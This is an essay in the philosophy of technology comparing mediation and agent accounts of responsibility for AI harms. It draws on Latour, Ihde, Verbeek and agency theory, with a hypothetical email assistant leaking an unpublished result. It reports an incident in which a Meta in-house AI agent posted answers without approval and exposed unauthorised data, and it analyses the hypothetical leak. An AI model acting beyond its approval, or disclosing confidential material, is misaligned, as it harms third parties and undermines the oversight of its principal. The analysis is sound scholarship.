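# Treating AI systems as mediators of human action rather than as independent agents

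## Three ways to describe what an AI system did

Mediation theory, a school in the philosophy of technology, holds that a technology changes what people perceive, want and do while they use it. This makes it more than a neutral tool, but not an actor in its own right. The French sociologist Bruno Latour and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed the idea before current AI systems existed. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the simple example of a search engine. Users do the searching, but the order in which the engine lists results influences what they see.

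Some AI systems now carry out long tasks without anyone choosing the individual steps, which makes it less clear who does what. When such a task ends in harm, people can describe the event in three ways. Instrumentalism, the view that a technology is neutral and only its use can be good or bad, treats the event as the misuse of a tool. An agent account explains it by the system's own goals, choices and dispositions. A mediation account starts from something a human did and traces how the system shaped it. The question is whether the mediation account explains harms from AI, and responsibility for them, better than the agent account does. Answering it takes some knowledge of how these systems work, because different people make different parts of them.

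### Models, harnesses and AI agents

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the function's parameters to improve its predictions. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model on the longer sequence, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

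A model only produces text, so it cannot send an email on its own. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and permissions and carries out its actions. If the model's output contains a request, in a fixed format, to send a particular message to a particular address, the harness recognises the format, sends the message, adds a note of the result to the model's input, and runs the model again.

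Liu's short definition of an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness executes only what the user's permissions allow. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In more conventional automation, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, whereas in an AI agent the model's output determines the next step. In the engineer's sense, then, an AI agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction. Whether it is also an agent in a philosophical or legal sense is a separate question.

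When an AI agent fails, either the model or the harness may need repair, and different companies often make the two. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats a test of an agent as a test of both parts working together. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a set of 50 coding tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in a harness named OpenCode and 12% in another named Cursor. That is roughly one success against six, so chance may account for some of the gap.

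### One leak in three settings

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives an example called the Secretary Agent. The head of a research group has an AI agent handle her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, turns down unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. She is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Her correspondents include students, collaborators, administrators and journalists, and she owes them different degrees of confidentiality. In one of the paper's hypothetical failures, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person.

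Baum and colleagues describe an agent that runs continuously and handles dozens of items an hour. The adaptation below adds the three settings, the journalist's enquiry and the details of the leak. In every setting, a journalist writes to ask what the group is working on, and the reply includes an unpublished result that the assistant took from an older exchange with a collaborator.

- **Setting A.** The assistant drafts, and the leader edits and sends. She reads the draft quickly, changes the greeting and presses Send.
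- **Setting B.** The assistant prepares the reply and shows her the recipient's name, a one-line summary ("Reply to press enquiry") and an approval button. She clicks it, as she has clicked some forty others that day.
- **Setting C.** The assistant works alone all day under general instructions that she wrote in the morning: answer routine questions, be helpful to the press, respect confidentiality. The reply goes out while she is teaching. She finds out when the journalist rings for a comment.

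The journalist receives the same words each time, but the system's autonomy differs. Autonomy here means how far the system acts without a human choosing or reviewing its particular actions.

### Three culprits and three repairs

An instrumentalist holds that the leader leaked the result by using a tool carelessly. In A she sent a text that was open in front of her, in B she approved one she had not read, and in C she handed confidential mail to software with a few vague instructions. On this view, the leader is at fault in every setting, and the remedy is to change her conduct by training her, forbidding her to send unread drafts, and disciplining her if she does it again. This account is convincing in A, less so in B, and still less in C, where her only careless act was writing the morning's instructions. Many people could write the same instructions without causing a leak. Her carelessness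 also does not explain, in any setting, how the result got into the reply.

On an agent account, the assistant disclosed the result. The account explains the reply by a disposition, such as a tendency to use anything in the mailbox when a correspondent asks a direct question. Blame falls on the assistant or on the company that trained the model. The remedy is to retrain the model, replace it, or test it for leaks before anyone gives it a mailbox. This description fits C most easily. In A, it sounds odd to say that the assistant disclosed anything, because it wrote a draft and a person sent it. The account's advantage is that a single disposition would explain the offending sentence in all three settings.

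A mediation account starts with the leader answering a journalist and describes how the assistant has changed that task. When she wrote her own mail, she disclosed the result only if she thought to include it and typed it. Now that she starts from a finished draft, she discloses it unless she notices the sentence and deletes it. In B, the summary omits the sentence, so she has nothing to notice. In C, she no longer handles individual replies, and all that remains of her action is a standing instruction.

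On this account, the leader shares responsibility with the designer of the approval screen and whoever let the harness draw on confidential exchanges when answering outsiders. The repairs are mostly to the harness. Without any change to the model, it could highlight every passage that comes from another conversation, show the full text whenever the recipient is outside the group, or block access to unpublished work while the assistant answers strangers. A university that can pay for only one repair this year would have to choose between a training course, a different model and a different screen.

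Journalists and a company spokesperson disagreed in much the same way about a real event, which the AI Incident Database lists under 18 March 2026. An engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, an employee followed it, and for almost two hours Meta staff had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see.

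The Information, which broke the story, blamed a "rogue AI agent" for "taking action without approval". But Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said in a statement quoted in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* comes closest to a mediation account, because the word "trusted" raises the question of what made the advice look trustworthy.

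There is little dispute about the facts. Clayton's version is convenient for Meta because it blames one employee rather than the tool. But a footer identified the answer as automated, and Clayton said the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. A mediation account therefore has to explain why the advice was persuasive even though the employee apparently knew where it came from.

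### What "responsible" can mean

Asking who was responsible for the leak combines several questions. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses them to locate common sources of dispute. We can describe the mailbox case with fewer concepts.

Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a faulty gasket is responsible for a car breaking down, though nobody blames the gasket. In this sense, the model, the harness, the leader's click, the journalist's question and the old exchange with the collaborator are all responsible for the leak. People usually have a purpose when they pick one of these as *the* cause. In Halpern's *Actual Causality*, a driver admits that it was pouring and that he was drunk, but says faulty brakes caused the accident, so he is suing the manufacturer.

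Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses share three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, could know what might follow, and was free to choose. In A the leader almost certainly meets all three. In B she had control, since she could have declined to click, but she knew little about what she was approving. In C she controlled the instructions but not the message.

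Other people meet some of the conditions too, and philosophers call the resulting difficulty in assigning blame the problem of many hands. The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and overconfidence all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. As in setting B, one operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them.

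A person can be legally responsible for harm without being to blame for it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop may owe the owner some compensation without being at fault. Legislators can also decide which descriptions of an event are accepted in court. Under Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They may still bring evidence about causation or about whether the harm was foreseeable.

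So if the collaborator sues over the leak in C, the leader in California cannot defend herself by saying that the assistant did it by itself, though she might by arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. The older negligence rule still applies to her. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee restated it in its analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. The legislature barred the first defense without having to settle whether an agent account of such a leak is false.

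All of this concerns a leak that has already happened, but responsibility is also a duty that exists beforehand. People hold a captain responsible for a wreck because the captain was already responsible for the ship's safety. In the mailbox case, Baum and colleagues first ask what the leader's role required her to protect, and then whether her instructions and later checks were adequate to protect it. They do not ask whether she foresaw the particular message, because anyone who delegates dozens of messages an hour gives up the ability to foresee each one. They also distinguish blame from answerability, the duty to explain and justify an outcome, so she may owe the collaborator an explanation even if she did nothing wrong.

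### Four tests of a better account

A careless click, a leaky model and a bad approval screen can all contribute to the same leak, so all three descriptions can be true. Calling one description "better" therefore has to mean that it better serves the purposes people want it for.

Part of that work is explaining the event. In B, the leader approved about forty messages without reading them, and one of them, to a journalist, leaked a result. Her carelessness isn't enough to explain the leak, because she was just as careless with the harmless messages. A good explanation has to include what was different about the message to the journalist.

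An account should also help to predict the next leak. An experiment can test the rival accounts by changing the model while keeping the approval screen, then keeping the model while changing the screen to show the full text. If the number of leaks changes mainly with the model, that favours the agent account; if mainly with the screen, the mediation account. C has no screen, so the experiment would have to vary the instructions and the permissions instead.

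The third test is whether an account assigns responsibility well. It should identify people who meet the conditions for the kind of responsibility at issue, without excusing anyone who neglected a duty or putting the blame on someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. An agent account fails this test if it holds only the assistant responsible, since software doesn't pay damages, but it may pass if it also traces responsibility to the company that trained the model.

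Finally, an account should guide prevention by identifying a change that somebody can make and whose drawbacks they will accept. In C, the leader could stop most leaks by reading every message before it went out, but she would then have to approve each one individually, which would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. Baum and colleagues make the same point about their own example.

An account can do well on one test and badly on another. Instrumentalism lets us identify a culprit at once but predicts very little about which messages will leak. Results may also change with the setting. The mediation account needs a human action for the system to shape. In A, such an action occurs right next to the leak, but in C the nearest one was writing a few lines of instructions, which someone did hours earlier while thinking about other things.

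## Mediation: how a technology changes the action it serves

The American philosopher Don Ihde, who founded postphenomenology, did much to develop the idea that a device changes the task it speeds up, as the assistant changes the research leader's work on her mail. Phenomenology, the older tradition behind it, studies how people experience the world and starts from the observation that their attention and action are always directed at something. Ihde added that a device usually stands between people and that thing.

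A short-sighted man can take off his glasses and compare the two views. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, discusses a harder case, the radio telescope, which converts radiation that no eye can see into something astronomers can interpret. They have no unaided view to check it against. The mailbox is more like the glasses, because the leader could always open the old exchange with her collaborator and read it herself. But she has fewer prompts to do so as she moves from setting A, where she edits a draft, to setting C, where the assistant works alone.

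### Ihde's four relations

Ihde sorted devices by where they stand between a person and the world. In an embodiment relation, people perceive or act through a device and stop noticing it, as with glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, they interpret what a device shows them about the world. FutureLearn, an online course provider, gives the examples of a brain scan and the beep of a metal detector. In an alterity relation, people deal with the device itself, such as a robot, somewhat as they would with another person, and pay less attention to the rest of the world. In a background relation, a device such as an air conditioner affects what goes on in the room without anyone paying attention to it.

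Language models can stand in all four relations. In *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025) discuss examples from Laaksoharju and colleagues (2023). A program that suggests a shorter or better version of what someone wants to say becomes part of how that person writes, which is an embodiment relation. Someone who asks a chatbot about the world and reads the answer has a hermeneutic relation to it, and someone who treats it as a conversation partner has an alterity relation. For the background relation, Laaksoharju and colleagues imagined a video call in which software translates the speakers and tidies up their rambling without anyone thinking about it.

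The mailbox assistant takes part in several of these relations at different times. When the leader touches up a draft and sends it as her own, the relation is close to embodiment. When she reads a one-line summary instead of the message, the relation is hermeneutic. In C, the assistant stays in the background all day until the journalist rings.

Ihde also held that every instrument amplifies some aspects of the world and reduces others. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) reports his example of a thermographic camera, which makes heat visible but loses or distorts much else. In B, the shortening lets the leader see at a glance what kind of message she has, but it also hides the leaked result. A designer who wants that speed therefore has to accept some loss and can only choose what is lost.

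Ihde claims only that a device creates "a path of least resistance", which people often follow, not that it determines what they do. Word processors, he says, made words as easy to delete as to write, and so changed the stage at which writers stop and revise. Drafting assistants move that stage again, to a point where a complete text already exists. The leader can still delete everything and start over, but she probably won't on a busy day.

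### Latour's four meanings of mediation

Latour starts from action, rather than from experience as Ihde does, and asks who or what performs it. He distinguished four meanings of technical mediation in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and reworked them in *Pandora's Hope* (1999).

**Change of goals.** Latour begins with two slogans from the American dispute over guns. "Guns kill people" suggests that a weapon can turn a law-abiding citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association answers, "Guns don't kill people; people kill people". On this instrumentalist view, the gun only speeds up what the gunman would have done anyway. Latour admits that he caricatures both sides.

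Latour then breaks the event into steps. An angry person wants revenge but can't get it directly, perhaps because they are too weak, so they make a detour and pick up a gun. If their original aim stays the same, the gun is an intermediary, which passes on unchanged whatever goes through it, and the NRA is right. If the gun's function replaces that aim, the person is the intermediary and the opposite slogan is right. He thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new aim appears that neither the person nor the gun had before. For example, someone who only wanted to injure now wants to kill. The gun is then a mediator, which alters what passes through it, and the new aim is a composite intention that belongs to the person and the gun together.

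Latour gives no figures for how often users' goals change in this way, and the idea fits the mailbox example imperfectly. The leader in A never comes to want the result disclosed. She discloses it without noticing because her view of the message has changed, so Ihde's point about reduction explains the leak better than a change of goals does.

**Composition.** A chimpanzee that wants a banana out of reach picks up a stick, finds it too blunt, and sharpens it before trying again. Latour writes that the chimp plus the stick "reach" the banana, with a plural verb, because neither could have reached it alone. Similarly, he says that the U.S. Air Force flies, not the B-52s themselves. For the leaked reply, composition gives the university only a list of causes, which doesn't identify the part to repair.

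"Blackboxing" is Latour's term for the process that hides the joint work of an object's parts and their makers while everything runs smoothly, and a breakdown reverses it. For example, a lecturer hardly notices an overhead projector until it breaks down. Repairers then gather round, and the single object turns out to be a lens, a bulb and other parts, each with its own function and makers.

The leader in C thought of "the assistant" as one thing until the journalist called. When she asked what went wrong, she found that it involved a model from one company, a harness from another, a permission somebody had set, and her own instructions from that morning. An agent account attributes the leak to the assistant as a whole, without separating these parts. That is reasonable if the same leak occurs whichever harness the model runs in. If a different permission would have prevented the leak, the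 explanation needs to include the permission.

**Delegation.** Latour gives the example of a university that wants drivers to slow down on campus. Instead of putting up signs, its engineers install a speed bump, which in French is called a "sleeping policeman". Drivers who would ignore an appeal to protect students now slow down to protect their suspension. Either reason serves the university's purpose, and the bump carries out the engineers' decision day and night without them being there. Latour argues that the material changes the message, because concrete gives drivers a different reason to slow down than a sign would, and they cannot negotiate with it.

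The leader's instruction to "respect confidentiality" is like a road sign because it works only if the model applies it correctly to each message. Blocking the assistant's access to unpublished work while it answers strangers would be more like a speed bump, since it would protect the work even if the model misjudged what was confidential. It would also block harmless uses, just as a speed bump slows ambulances.

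### What ultrasound does to expectant parents

Latour's examples are short and simple, while Verbeek's study of ultrasound in pregnancy examines a single technology at length and concerns a serious decision. When he wrote, Dutch clinics offered every pregnant couple two scans. The first, between weeks 10 and 12, dated the pregnancy and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the fetus's neck fold, usually together with a blood test. The second, at 20 weeks, looked for physical defects. Dutch law allowed abortion until week 24 under certain conditions.

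Verbeek concludes that ultrasound presents the fetus as a separate person, whereas instrumentalists could say that the scanner just shows what is there anyway. By his figures, a fetus at 11 weeks is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn baby. The image also shows the fetus apart from the mother's body, as if it were floating in space. It may reveal the sex, so that parents can start using a name, and many put the first print in the baby album.

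The separation affects the parents too. Health professionals now know things about the fetus that the mother once knew best. The womb begins to look like an environment that someone should monitor for the baby's safety. Fathers tend to feel more involved, partly because employers give them time off for a medical scan more readily than for a visit to the midwife.

The scanner's measurements also make the fetus a possible patient. The neck-fold test gives a probability, and parents who want certainty need an amniocentesis, in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb. Verbeek puts the risk of miscarriage from the procedure at about 1 in 250, which in many cases is higher than the risk of Down's syndrome that led to the amniocentesis. Parents who go ahead risk losing a healthy child to find out whether it has the syndrome.

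For Verbeek, ultrasound's most important effect is that it turns expectant parents into people who must decide about the life of their unborn child. Declining the scan also becomes a decision, and it stands out where almost everybody accepts. Even couples who only want a due date may study the practitioner's face for a hint about the neck fold.

Much of the evidence for this is second-hand. Verbeek interprets other people's studies and cites a newspaper report that the 20-week scan seemed to be increasing abortions for lesser defects such as a harelip. He does not compare parents who had scans with parents who did not. He also says that ultrasound can strengthen parents' attachment by showing them a lifelike image, or lead them to end the pregnancy by giving them a risk figure. His analysis therefore predicts what decision parents will face, but not what they will choose.

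That is still more than instrumentalism predicts, and it helps with setting B. Ultrasound gives parents information along with the decision. The approval button also makes someone a decision-maker, but it gives them almost no information.

### Where Verbeek leaves Latour

Latour treats people and things symmetrically. Holding a gun makes a person different, and a gun in someone's hand is different from a gun in a drawer. He calls both actants, meaning anything, human or not, that makes a difference to an action. He writes that his analysis may end with ready-made human subjects but cannot start with them.

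Verbeek agrees that action and even moral agency belong to people and technologies in combination, and he rejects the idea of a human "prime mover" behind every act. But as Arzroomchilar and Novotný note, he thinks an account of moral agency must also explain how its human and nonhuman elements differ. He also still asks what technology does to human existence, an older question that Latour's network approach tends to leave out.

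Verbeek's account of freedom, which draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, shows the difference. Parents cannot escape the influence of ultrasound, since even refusing it is a response to it, but they can decide how to relate to that influence. They might accept a scan only to date the pregnancy, or ask for the risk figure to prepare for a disabled child while ruling out amniocentesis. Verbeek regards this relation to outside influences, rather than their absence, as freedom, and scanners have no comparable freedom with respect to parents.

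In Verbeek's version, the leader can therefore ask what kind of correspondent her assistant is turning her into and rearrange her work in response, which the assistant does not do for her. Symmetry gives her no such special position, and it also raises the problem of whether anyone can still be blamed.

### Pitt's defence of neutral tools

Most philosophers of technology reject the view that tools are neutral, and Heyndels observes that explicit defences of it are hard to find. The clear exception is an article by Joseph Pitt from 2014, which takes its title from the gun slogan. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out Pitt's argument in two premises:

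1. A technological artifact contains values in a more than trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.

It follows that artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt does not argue for the first premise directly, so Miller reconstructs two defences of it. One is Pitt's pragmatism, which holds that a distinction has meaning only if it makes a practical difference. The other is his definition of a value as an endorsement that motivates action, since people can hardly act on something they cannot recognise. Miller replies that whether a value is present and whether anyone can detect it are separate questions. High bars between the seats of city benches keep homeless people from lying down, and they work better because most passers-by never think about them. Miller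 also rejects the definition, because someone can value mathematical beauty without any urge to do mathematics.

For the second premise, Pitt uses a story about Long Island. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, the planner Robert Moses had bridges built too low for buses to pass under, which kept Black passengers away from the beaches. Other scholars dispute the history, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. Pitt asks where on the blueprint the racism is. The blueprint shows the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks one number as a value and the other as mere engineering. Pitt also asks whose values a football stadium would contain, since the university president, the players and the students all see something different in it.

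Miller answers that people do infer values from artifacts. One computer game teaches girls to program, and its design documents list autonomy and gender equity among its aims. More generally, he proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. Disagreement about what the stadium means does not make everything subjective. A five-dollar bill is money because people collectively treat it as such, and it stays money even if one person disagrees.

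Miller's test is inconclusive for the approval screen in B. The one-line summary might embody a preference for speed over confidentiality, but it has another reasonable justification, which is that people don't want to read forty full messages on a phone. Miller offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so failing them does not show that the screen is neutral.

The mediation account can be true even if Pitt is right that artifacts contain no values, because a screen without values can still hide a sentence from the person approving it.

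Miller is sympathetic to mediation theory but finds a weakness in how its supporters argue for it. Verbeek writes that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman and the other person a potential victim. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and became sure that he would eventually pull the trigger. Miller asks whose experience counts if the case against technological neutrality rests on how it feels to hold a gun.

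Verbeek could reply that mediation depends on the setting, and that an army base differs from the South Bronx. But then the theory has to specify in advance which settings matter, or it will fit any result. Claims about behaviour are easier to check than claims about feeling, because a count of leaks under two different screens does not depend on how anyone felt.

### A text to read or a partner in conversation

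Postphenomenologists disagree about which of Ihde's relations best describes ChatGPT. They have mostly approached digital technology as something people read, and Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024) start from this view in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*. Users interpret ChatGPT's output as they would any other text. But unlike a thermometer, they argue, ChatGPT has already interpreted something before the user starts reading. It takes in a text and produces a meaningful reply, so they call it a "hermeneutic agent" that helps to make meaning. They worry that its habitual phrasings will become the normal way of describing the world.

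Hongladarom and van der Vaeren call this argument speculative. Their evidence is that the output is coherent enough for everyday purposes, such as polishing business emails. This shows that readers can use the text, but not that the system has goals or makes choices, as it would have to if it were an agent.

Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann think the alterity relation matters more and that the interface produces it. People could use ChatGPT on the laptops and phones they already owned. In earlier applications built on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the user wrote the beginning of a text and the model continued it. In 2022, ChatGPT introduced a chat window instead. People had spent years messaging friends and colleagues through such windows, and they brought those habits to ChatGPT. It became what Ihde called a "quasi-other", something people respond to much as they would to a person, without having to believe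 it is one.

The two readings are compatible. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann grant that a person who asks ChatGPT about the weather is also using it to learn about the world. One reading places ChatGPT's influence in the wording of its answers, and the other places it in the form of the exchange. A designer who thinks of the output as a text will want to mark its sources, while one who thinks of it as a quasi-other will also want to change how it addresses people.

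The idea of a quasi-other may also explain why the employee at Meta trusted the AI agent's answer despite its footer. The answer appeared in a forum thread, where staff are used to getting help from one another. On Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann's account, a footer could correct what the employee believed about the author without breaking the habit of taking a colleague's advice. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Meta case, and a simpler possible explanation is that the employee found the answer technically convincing.

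### What counts as a technology

The theory has a gap when applied to software. Ihde insisted that technologies are material things. When the philosopher Andreas Kaminski asked him whether mathematics might count as a technology, Ihde answered that it would first have to take material form, for example in a computer. Kaminski replied that it is unclear what the material part of a digital device is, because one can describe it in terms of electrical states, machine code, logic or a programming language.

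*Beyond the means?*, a 2025 thesis, raises a related objection. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that modern technology has an essence, which is to make everything in the world show up as raw material for use. Ihde and Verbeek, who wanted to move beyond Heidegger, dropped that idea and turned to particular devices. The thesis argues that this undermines their attempt to evaluate technology, and that their theory ends up continuing instrumentalism instead of replacing it. The objection has force in the ultrasound study, where Verbeek asks how parents might use scans more deliberately but spends little time on why a society should want to measure every pregnancy.

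As Arzroomchilar and Novotný present it, Verbeek replies that Heidegger looked in the wrong direction, going back from technology to whatever made it possible, and so had little to say about what any given device does to its users. Latour goes further and denies that there is anything to define, writing that "technical" is a good adjective but "technique" is "a lousy noun".

For many purposes this reply is good enough. We can find out whether a different screen reduces leaks without defining technology. With software, though, it is still unclear what does the mediating, since the laptop stays the same while the applications on it change. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann propose to treat user interfaces as "quasi-material", because an interface steers people much as the shape of a physical tool does. That works for A and B but helps less in C, where the leader sees no interface while the assistant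 is answering her mail.

### Power

Critics also say that the theory neglects power. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) collects the main versions of this criticism. David Kaplan warned that without political economy and history, postphenomenology risks being "naïve to power". Andrew Feenberg wanted it to study "humans" and technology in the plural, because technologies also form groups with common interests. A description of one user and one device leaves out who designed the device, who profits from it and who had no say.

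In reply, Verbeek, again following Foucault, treats power as part of mediation, because whatever shapes how people see and act already exercises power over them. Other defenders point out that the "human" in Ihde's scheme was never an isolated individual. Longo and Kudina draw on Hannah Arendt, who held that politics takes place where people appear before one another and judge what they see. Their example is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. These users dispute the description, edit it, show it to friends and compare it with shared ideas of what a person should be like, so the exchange is not as private as it looks.

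Longo and Kudina also reject the common demand to open the "black box" of an algorithm so that the public can judge it. They compare this demand to the question of a visitor who has seen the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Reading the code would not reveal what is politically at stake, and people can work that out without it. Drivers for ride-sharing companies, for instance, have found ways to exploit Uber's surge pricing without ever seeing the algorithm.

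This reply shows that users are less passive than some critics assume. It does less to answer Kaplan, because the drivers have adapted to a pricing rule they did not set and cannot repeal. The mailbox case is harder still to answer, because the collaborator whose result leaked never used the assistant and so had no output to dispute or edit. Somebody else decided that the harness could read the old exchange, and a close study of the leader and her screen could miss the collaborator altogether.

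Mediation theory allows a wider view, though it does not require anyone to look for one. Latour says the gun could be redescribed as something the gun lobby puts into the hands of children, which turns an object into an institution. Similarly, the assistant could be described as a product that a company sells to universities and that gains access to the mail of people who never agreed to it.

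## Agency: what is claimed when a system is called an agent

A company that sells such an assistant will probably call it an agent, but may use the word only in the engineer's sense. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) map 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents for software engineers and warn that agency means something rather different in philosophy.

Someone who calls the mailbox assistant an agent may be claiming that it acts on beliefs and desires, that it behaves in certain observable ways, that people predict it best by ascribing goals to it, or that it can do right and wrong. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

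### Acting on beliefs and desires

The standard theory of action owes most to the philosopher Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains, it holds that people act intentionally when the right mental states cause what they do in the right way. For example, the research leader wants publicity for her group and believes that answering a journalist will bring it, and the desire and belief together cause her to press Send.

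The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude accidents. Suppose the leader secretly wants the result to get out, and wanting this makes her so nervous that her hand slips and hits the button. Her desire caused the message to go, but she didn't send it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and according to the encyclopedia, such cases are the theory's most serious problem.

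The same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In the encyclopedia's example, you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. You didn't mean to alert anyone, but you still did so, because you meant to turn on the light. Likewise, in setting A, the leader who edits and sends the draft means to answer the journalist and discloses the result without meaning to. The assistant disclosed the result in this sense only if it did something intentionally.

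*AI Wellbeing* (2025) offers a reason to think that some systems qualify. It discusses the "language agents" that Park and colleagues built to populate a simulated town called Smallville. The software records what each character observes and uses a language model to form a plan from the character's beliefs and desires. This closely resembles the everyday way of explaining why people do things, although a sentence in a file labelled "desire" may not be a desire.

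Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that whatever meaning a model's output has derives from people, as the meaning of a road sign does. Picking a token at random from the model's probabilities adds variety but not choice. This description of the mechanism is accurate, but it can't by itself settle whether the model is an agent, because a brain has a mechanism too.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers Grindrod's argument, which borrows from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that a model's words are about things in the world if the model produces them by relying on a mapping between its internal states and those things. The overview replies that the words could then have meaning without the model performing the mapping intentionally. It finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people ascribe to them.

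### Leaving the mind out

The philosophers Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the question of mental states altogether. They have three criteria for an agent:

- **Interactivity.** It responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy.** It can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which its state changes.

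Autonomy in this sense concerns what sets the system off, not whether a person reviews its actions.

Floridi and Sanders apply these criteria at a level of abstraction, which is a chosen set of features to observe in the system. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, illustrate this with a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. Someone who sees the CVs going in and the ratings coming out, but not the algorithm, will find the program interactive, autonomous and adaptable.

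Whether the mailbox assistant meets the criteria also depends on the level. In setting C, where the assistant works alone, the leader sees it send reminders nobody asked for and adjust its style as the mailbox fills up. An engineer with access to the logs sees that a timer or an incoming message triggered every run, and that the model's parameters never changed. The leader can call the assistant autonomous and adaptable, the engineer can deny both, and neither is mistaken. The criteria are therefore a poor way to settle a dispute over a leak, because each side can choose the level that suits it.

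The criteria also leave out goals. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, add goal-directed behaviour as a fourth condition because people usually build artificial systems to meet specific objectives. They conclude that systems built on large models arguably show more agency than any earlier kind of AI.

### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The leader takes this stance when she expects her assistant to "try to please" the press. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory think the system must also have the right internal states.

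MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, and there is cheese to the left or to the right with equal probability. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The measure compares two ways of predicting its moves, using the average natural logarithm of the probability that each gives to what the mouse actually does:

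- A predictor who assumes nothing gives each direction a probability of 0.5, which scores ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- A predictor who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes errs does best by giving the cheese side 0.8. This scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

The improvement, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect.

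A system's score is relative to a particular goal, so the assistant could score high for arranging meetings and low for protecting secrets. But the score is based only on what the system does in the circumstances at hand, and a system can do exactly the right thing by luck.

### Would it have acted differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, deal with luck by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. On their definition, a system is an agent if it would have adopted a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, had its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it knew that customers reacted differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

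Suppose the leader has an assistant reply to people she would like to meet. Short replies get a meeting 80% of the time and long ones 50%. One version of the assistant learns from its results, and another follows a fixed rule to keep replies short. Both send short replies and get about 80 meetings per hundred, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them. Then the recipients' tastes change, and long replies get a meeting 80% of the time and short ones 50%.

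| | Short replies win | Long replies win | Learner sends | Fixed rule sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 80% | 50% | short | short |
| After the swap | 50% | 80% | long | short |

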